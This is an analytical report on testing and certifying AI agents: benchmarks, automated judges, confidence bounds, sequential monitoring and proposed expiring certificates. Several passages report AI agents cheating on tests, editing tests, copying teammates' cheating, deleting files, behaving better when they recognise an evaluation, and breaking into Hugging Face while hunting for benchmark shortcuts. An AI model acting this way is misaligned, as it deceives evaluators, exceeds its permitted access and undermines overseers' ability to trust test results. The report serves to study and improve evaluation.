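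Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. It has joined leading laboratories in offering prizes for attacking models, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, as Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* mentions, and OpenAI's models took the first four places for honesty. These ties would be hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business.

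None of this shows that the scores are biased. Google scored higher than OpenAI on prompt injection, and anyone can download the results for each model and environment. But the test items are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. A second organisation with no ties to the laboratories could run the same scenarios under a confidentiality agreement.

### Do the scenarios resemble real use?

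All three schemes depend on someone's choice of what to test. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough picture of what users complain about, based on 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Its automated classifier labelled 43 per cent as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and only 6 per cent as reward hacking. People notice deleted files more readily than subtle cheating, so the true share of reward hacking is probably higher. Even so, a buyer who looked only at a reward hacking score would miss much of what users complain about.

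The rates do not carry over directly to ordinary work either. A score of 62.8 per cent comes from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to detect cheating, while many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

Teams of agents are harder to assess, because a low cheating rate for a single agent may be weak evidence of how a hundred copies of it will behave when they share work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

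AIUC revises its scenarios quarterly to keep them relevant. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public contests. In one contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Contests of this size are good evidence that the attacks are real and current, but weaker evidence about accidents, because the participants, unlike most users, are trying to cause harm.

### When the automated judge is wrong

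A judge's mistakes can hide real differences between models as well as add noise. Suppose that AILuminate's judge caught 90 per cent of bad answers but also flagged 2 per cent of acceptable ones. If the reference gave 100 bad answers out of 10,000 and the careers chatbot gave 350, or 3.5 times as many, the chatbot should be rated "Poor". But the judge would flag 288 answers from the reference and 508 from the chatbot, only 1.8 times as many, so the chatbot would get a "Fair". As models become safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged answers and this distortion grows.

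Some evidence suggests that automated judges work well in clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could easily cheat on, for instance by editing the tests. It compared an AI judge with human reviewers and found the judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. The deleted file in Gray Swan's example is less clear-cut, because a judge has to decide whether the agent should have known that another team needed it.

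People can check what an automated judge flags, but they rarely have time to read everything it passes. When NIST, the US standards institute, used an automated tool to search old test records for cheating, human reviewers confirmed every case NIST reported, but NIST warned that the tool could have missed others.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of the problem by planting a loophole in each task, so software can reliably detect whether an agent used it. The method cannot count cheating through loopholes that nobody planted, so it would work best alongside a judge.

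### Training to the test

Developers have a reason to train for a test that customers read about. AILuminate's hidden prompts and Gray Swan's private items stop them from training a model on the exact questions. MLCommons could check how much this matters by comparing models' results on AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts. A model that gave 100 bad answers on the practice set and 300 on an equally difficult hidden set would probably have learned the practice questions rather than how to answer safely in general.

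Keeping the test questions secret does not stop a developer from training on similar ones, which makes the result misleading unless the model also becomes safer elsewhere. Secrecy also does not stop a developer from testing several versions and publishing only the best result. If a developer could test ten equally safe versions that averaged 250 bad answers, luck alone would bring the published figure down to about 226.

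AIUC-1 is more exposed, because AIUC shows the company its weaknesses and helps fix them before the tests. This helps the agent's users if the repairs are general, but if the company only blocks the attacks AIUC tried, the agent may pass and still be easy to fool. New attacks every quarter reduce this risk if the company does not see them in advance.

### Models that recognise a test

Hidden questions do not help if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness as one of three main limits of testing a finished model shortly before release.

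When a model can detect that it is being tested, its good scores are harder to trust than its bad ones. Cheating in 63 per cent of runs is a problem even if the model detected the test, unless it cheats only when it treats the situation as having no real consequences. If a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, it may be honest or it may have detected the test, and the score alone can't show which.

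More realistic scenarios should help, but testers cannot easily confirm that a model treats them as real use. An AIUC-1 certifier has the company's cooperation, which public trackers lack, so it could mix test cases into an agent's normal work and compare the results with the agent's logs from the same week. A large difference would suggest that the agent behaves differently when tested.

Apollo Research instead wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to provide such evaluators, but July's break-in at Hugging Face is a strong example in its favor. OpenAI's agents broke in while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, which is usually all that outside testers see.

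## Proposals for certificates that expire or state a failure rate

AIUC-1 certificates expire and Gray Swan publishes failure rates, but a company cannot learn from either how often an agent will fail in its own business. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certificates that state this rate, with a level of confidence and an expiry. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes turning the evidence about a system into a machine-readable permission for one use in one place. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI agents now find security flaws so fast that a certificate can become worthless even if the product does not change.

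### How much a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the applicant-ranking company's interview-booking agent handles 299 independent test requests without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The confidence level describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most one time in 20.

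If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the exact number of failure-free tests needed: 29 for a limit of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

A system can also fail some tests and still qualify. In deVadoss's main example, the limit is a 5 per cent failure rate and the auditor runs 400 tests. The system passes with up to 11 failures, or 2.75 per cent. It does not pass with 12, although that is only 3 per cent, because a system that really fails 5 per cent of the time could too easily get that result by chance.

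### Why repeated checks need different statistics

If the company checks the agent every month and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the agent never gets worse.

More frequent checks make false alarms more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary statistical test after every new observation and got false alarms in 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing had changed. The company could divide the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among its twelve checks, but it would have to fix the number of checks in advance, and each check would be less sensitive.

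Sequential methods let the monitor check the results as often as needed. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain these methods as a form of betting in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Suppose the monitor starts with one imaginary euro and bets that the agent fails more than 5 per cent of the time. Each failure doubles the money, and each success multiplies it by 0.947. If the agent fails exactly 5 per cent of the time, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 is about 1. If it fails less often, the bet loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the euro ever grows to 20 is at most one in 20, so the monitor can sound an alarm at 20 euros and keep the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent.

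If the agent fails 10 of its first 100 requests, the euro grows to about €7.90. Another 10 failures in the next 100 requests take it to about €62, so the alarm sounds during the second hundred. If the agent fails only 5 of the first 100, the euro shrinks to 19 cents.

An alarm may also go off when the agent hasn't changed. If an AI model judges the agent's work, an update to the judge can lower the scores. Li proposes having the judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of examples that people have already marked. A shift in those scores suggests that the judge has changed. In 60 runs with a real change of judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the agent.

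### What a conformance claim contains

deVadoss, who works at the InterWork Alliance in Washington, calls the proposed certificate a conformance claim. These are its main elements, with invented values for the booking agent:

| Element | Meaning | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest | A digital fingerprint of the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits | The fingerprint of version 3 |
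| Declared mixture | The share of each kind of task the system will face | Simple bookings, changes and requests for disability adjustments |
| Failure threshold | The failure rate that the system must stay below | 5% |
| Certification level | The highest acceptable chance of certifying a system that fails at or above the threshold | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level | The highest acceptable chance of a false alarm during monitoring | 5% |
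| Horizon | How many tasks the claim covers before it expires | 20,000 requests |
| Fallback | What takes over when the claim ends | Recruiters book the interviews |

The procedure has five steps:

1. The company declares the configuration and the mixture.
2. An auditor tests the agent on fresh tasks in the declared proportions and certifies it if there are few enough failures.
3. The company puts the agent to work, and a sequential test monitors it.
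4. The claim ends when the alarm sounds, the configuration changes or the horizon runs out, and the recruiters take over.
5. To use the agent again, the company needs a new audit.

deVadoss would treat any change to the configuration as a substantial modification under the AI Act. This removes the argument over which changes matter, but it means that correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would end the claim.

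Srivastava proposes a milder rule, in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critically. A major model update would invalidate tests that depend critically on the model, but evidence that a separate program blocks excessive refunds could remain valid. A small patch might require only a review. However, many small patches can add up to a large change, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit on them.

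### The error budget

A company whose agent fails an audit can apply again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If the agent fails exactly as often as the threshold and each audit has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, 24 attempts give a 71 per cent chance of at least one false certificate. An error budget limits this risk across all the attempts. deVadoss compares three ways to handle it:

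- **Halving** allows a 2.5 per cent risk of error at the first audit, 1.25 per cent at the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent.
- **Fixed reset** allows the full 5 per cent every time, so nothing limits the total.
- **Alpha-investing** treats the budget like money. Each audit spends some of it, and each certificate earns some back, so a company that keeps failing finds it harder to pass by luck.

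deVadoss simulated 24 successive applications. Seventy per cent of the systems failed 2 per cent of the time, which was acceptable, and the rest failed exactly 5 per cent of the time, which was not:

| Method | Chance of at least one false certificate | Approximate share of certificates that were false | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
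| Alpha-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

Halving protects the public best but eventually makes certification almost impossible, even for good systems. deVadoss argues that alpha-investing is more sustainable because it limits the share of certificates that are false, which may matter more to a regulator than whether any are false. In this simulation, however, fixed reset did better than alpha-investing on all three measures. The reason to prefer alpha-investing is its guarantee, which would matter most if a large majority of applicants had unacceptable systems.

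A company could also get a fresh budget by presenting one deployment as several. deVadoss would therefore set one budget for the whole company, which could divide it among its systems.

### How a company could cheat, and how an average can mislead

The claim depends on the mix of requests the company declares. Suppose the booking agent fails on 2 per cent of simple bookings, 6 per cent of changes and 20 per cent of requests for disability adjustments. If these make up 60, 25 and 15 per cent of its real work, it fails 5.7 per cent of the time overall and has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing deVadoss's 400-test audit. If the company declares shares of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the failure rate in the audit drops to 2.7 per cent and the chance of passing rises to about 60 per cent.

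deVadoss would compare the declaration with the tasks that arrive later and fine the company according to the difference. In the simulations, only 2 per cent of companies declared the true mixture when there was no fine. Where the system was really unacceptable, it got a certificate 46 per cent of the time. A large enough fine cut that to 0.2 per cent. But someone has to see the company's real traffic to calculate the fine, and deVadoss suggests the cloud providers and app stores that carry it.

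A system may also recognise an audit and behave better. In a sealed audit, the auditor randomly chooses which real tasks to examine and locks in the choice with a cryptographic code before the first task arrives, so the system cannot tell which tasks will be examined. In one calculation, a system failed 6 per cent of the time but made 60 per cent fewer mistakes when it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, an ordinary audit would wrongly certify it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a sealed audit. But a sealed audit requires the system to be doing real work already, so the company would need to run a supervised trial period before certification.

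Even an accurate average failure rate can hide a group that the system treats badly. If the failure rate is 15 per cent for 1 per cent of applicants and 2 per cent for everyone else, a 400-test audit with a 5 per cent limit still certifies the system 85 per cent of the time, and it examines only about four people from the small group. deVadoss calculates that an audit sampling people in their natural proportions would need 31,200 tests to establish that the group's own rate is acceptable. Testing the group separately would take 312, provided the auditor can find enough suitable cases. Li found the same problem in monitoring, where a monitor that combined all topics never raised an alarm for a mild decline in one of them.

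Monitoring can also miss a moderate rise in the overall failure rate. In deVadoss's simulations, when the failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 per cent, the alarm always sounded, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose only to 8 per cent, the alarm sounded within 1,000 tasks in only 45 per cent of runs.

Switching to the fallback also takes up recruiters' time. If the agent fails on 20 per cent of requests and recruiters fail on 1 per cent, the switch prevents 19 failures per 100 requests. It is worthwhile only if the harm from those failures would outweigh the cost of the recruiters' time. A regulator that counted only AI failures would always see the switch as an improvement.

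### A permission for one use in one place

Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score is about whether an AI system may operate in a particular setting. The same brain-scan software could have permission in one country's hospitals and not in another's. An assessor gives the system five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval:

- **Risk:** how likely and how severe the harm would be.
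- **Alignment:** how well the system follows people's goals, professional norms and the law.
- **Externality:** how it affects third parties, for example through discrimination.
- **Control:** how reliably people can override or stop it.
- **Auditability:** how complete and trustworthy its logs and data records are.

By default, the system gets permission only if all five scores reach the minimums authorities set for that use and place. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also be above the minimum. Policies can set other rules, such as a weighted average for low-risk office software or priority for Control and Auditability in national security.

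To see what the default rule changes, suppose a regulator requires at least 70 on every score for software that reads brain scans in hospitals:

| Score | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 92 | 76 |
| Alignment | 90 | 74 |
| Externality | 88 | 75 |
| Control | 45 | 73 |
| Auditability | 90 | 77 |
| Average | 81 | 75 |
| All at least 70? | No | Yes |

Product A has the higher average, but doctors cannot reliably stop it when it malfunctions. An average would let its other scores make up for that. Product B meets all five minimums, but if the confidence interval for its Control score ran from 68 to 78, the stricter safety-critical rule would exclude it too.

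Under the minimum rule, each additional score raises the chance that a measurement error will block a good product. If each of five independent scores had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly falling short, the product would have a 23 per cent chance of being wrongly refused. Srivastava goes further and gives no scores to the 13 aspects of a system that the R-BED method examines, so that strength in one can never offset weakness in another.

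A system would be approved, approved with conditions such as a mandatory human veto, or denied. An approved system would get a digitally signed certificate stating its permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate automatically. The authorities could suspend or revoke it after an incident, after an unapproved change, or when they raise the minimum requirements.

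The certificate also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence, so anyone with the files can tell whether someone altered them after the fingerprint was made. Saparning says this would expose fake audits, but a report that was false from the start would still match its fingerprint.

The scoring is the least developed part of the proposal. Saparning gives no formula for turning evidence into a score, no example of a minimum score, and no explanation of which scores lead to approval with conditions. The definition of Risk also conflicts with the rule, because if a high Risk score means more harm, requiring a high score would approve the most dangerous systems. Saparning presumably intends higher scores for both Risk and Externality to mean a safer system.

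The operator of such a scheme could become very powerful. Saparning predicts that the scheme will gain "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" once regulators and insurers depend on it, and presents these as strategic advantages. Hospitals and software companies would pay higher fees and have no other certifier to use. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the scoring method and letting several accredited bodies issue the certificates.

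### Certificates that age because attackers improve

Mayoral-Vilches writes about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, whether or not they contain AI. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must keep fixing flaws afterwards. But the product needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification.

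If an AI agent found a way into a certified security camera, burglars could switch the camera off while its certificate was still valid. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the law assumes that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a product's flaws are knowable when it goes on sale, that attacks are rare enough to notice, and that repairs keep up. AI agents only weaken the first assumption, because a manufacturer that learns of more flaws than it can fix at once can still fix the most dangerous ones first. They invalidate the other three, so even a manufacturer that follows every procedure can end up with a misleading certificate.

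The paper's main evidence is the time between the public disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploit. The median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures cover only the roughly 1 per cent of flaws that attackers went on to exploit. As Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed, so it is not proof that such agents caused it. The fall still shows that a certificate based on the flaws known at launch soon becomes a poor guide to security.

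The paper proposes continuous conformity, in which a certificate would mean that a defensive AI agent, under human supervision, keeps attacking the product and fixing the vulnerabilities it finds. Assessors would also use a regularly updated description of what attackers can do, and a major advance in attack methods could trigger a reassessment.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics and tested the idea with the company's own product, the Robot Immune System. An attacking agent achieved 79 per cent of its objectives against a humanoid robot without the product and 14 per cent with it. Against a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75 and 8 per cent. The product combines an AI agent with a firewall and other conventional defences. The test compared the whole product with no protection, so it cannot show how much the defending agent contributed, even though the paper proposes that the law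 rely on that agent.

A law requiring continuous defence by AI agents would bring Alias Robotics customers, so independent researchers should repeat the tests before lawmakers act on them. But the criticism of the law doesn't depend on the company's product, and neither does the idea of reassessing products when attack methods improve.

### Little experience outside simulations

None of the three papers reports a trial with a regulator. deVadoss presents mathematical proofs and simulations but no tests of a real AI system. Saparning presents an untested design. Mayoral-Vilches reports tests on two real robots, which show that a defence can work but not that anyone can run a certification scheme based on it.

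*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposed testing and modelling systems throughout their lives. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), which concerns robots and other AI with a physical body, proposed widening a system's permissions when it performs well and withdrawing them if its performance declines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed that auditors of leading AI companies examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, while software monitors the models' behaviour for changes. After an important change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded pending review.

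Medicine has the closest thing to field experience. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme that monitors imaging AI in several healthcare facilities after deployment. The College is a professional body and does not license the software, but its programme could help show how quickly hospitals can collect reliable results, which is a practical question for any certificate that expires.

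Some errors show up within days, such as an agent booking the wrong interview, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) examines monitoring with substitute measures in the meantime. If a bank certified its credit-scoring system on that basis, the certificate would be only as reliable as the link between those measures and actual repayment.

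### Should legal permission depend on such scores?

Test cases often resemble each other more than real ones do. Suppose the company's 299 test requests are really 23 different requests, each in 13 wordings, and the agent gets either all the wordings of a request right or all of them wrong. The company then has only 23 independent tests, and a result with no failures shows a failure rate below 12 per cent, not 1 per cent. Sealed audits solve much of this problem by sampling real tasks, but they measure only past performance. Fortune (2026) published an argument that no one can foresee every tool an AI system will use, including tools that do not exist yet. An expiry date limits how long people rely on an old sample, and monitoring may catch a change sooner.

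Failure rates for rare catastrophes are harder to certify. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) suggests certifying automatic brakes to an aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by direct testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The paper proposes using a statistical formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 2.3 billion billion samples to certify a rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, even if none of them failed. The braking example is only an illustration and includes no measured results.

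Testing the safeguards separately can help with less extreme risks. Srivastava divides expected harm into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards, and the severity of the result. Suppose the booking agent never tries to reveal private data in 299 tests. The company then deliberately causes 299 such attempts, and a filter blocks them all. With at least 90 per cent confidence, the chance of an attempt and the chance that the filter misses one are both below 1 per cent, so the chance of a leak is below 0.01 per cent. Showing this by testing for leaks directly would take about 23,000 trials without a leak. But the method works only if the forced failures resemble real ones, and it still cannot be used to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. For catastrophes, a regulator would do better to require limits on what the system can physically do than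 to accept a low measured failure rate.

Thresholds and weights express value judgements as numbers, which is another possible objection to them. A yes-or-no certificate also rests on value judgements, but they are harder to see. Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before the developer tests anything. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) instead lets the provider declare a threshold, as long as it is not below a minimum for the field. If a provider claimed 95 per cent robustness and allowed for a fall of three points, its system would have to reach 92 per cent, or the minimum if that was higher. This is practical where a good minimum exists. Otherwise, the provider still chooses its own pass mark, and Levy and Perl's approach is better for decisions about people's jobs or health.

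Live monitoring can intrude on the people it is meant to protect. *ARC* (2026) proposes that a delivery robot in a care home use thermal and depth sensors, with ordinary video only to diagnose faults, for a limited time and with permission. Similarly, an auditor of the booking agent could examine 400 sampled conversations under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the number of failures. That would protect most applicants and trade secrets, but deVadoss's check on the declared mixture would still let a cloud provider or app store learn what its customers use AI for. The company could send the provider or store only the totals for each kind of task, and the auditor could confirm them.

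Providers have the strongest complaint, because they need to know whether their product will still be legal next month. Under Saparning's scheme, a hospital could lose its software because a regulator raised a minimum requirement, even if neither the software nor its results had changed. Notice periods would help. Under Srivastava's proposal, some evidence can support an existing permission until a retest deadline, but it can't be used to expand the system's powers. deVadoss points out that aircraft already operate on similar terms, since an airworthiness certificate remains valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance. Conditions fixed in advance might give providers more certainty than the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications.

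False alarms are a more serious threat to that certainty, because the guarantees of sequential methods hold only if their assumptions do. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), which used real forecasting data, one kind of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The harm in the system studied came from the automatic response to alarms. An alarm should therefore end a permission automatically only where the fallback is safe. Recruiters lose some time if the booking agent stops, but if the brain-scan software stops, doctors may have to read scans in the order they arrive, and a patient with a bleed could wait behind 20 healthy people. An alarm about the brain-scan software should therefore call in someone who can judge within hours whether stopping it is riskier than keeping it running.
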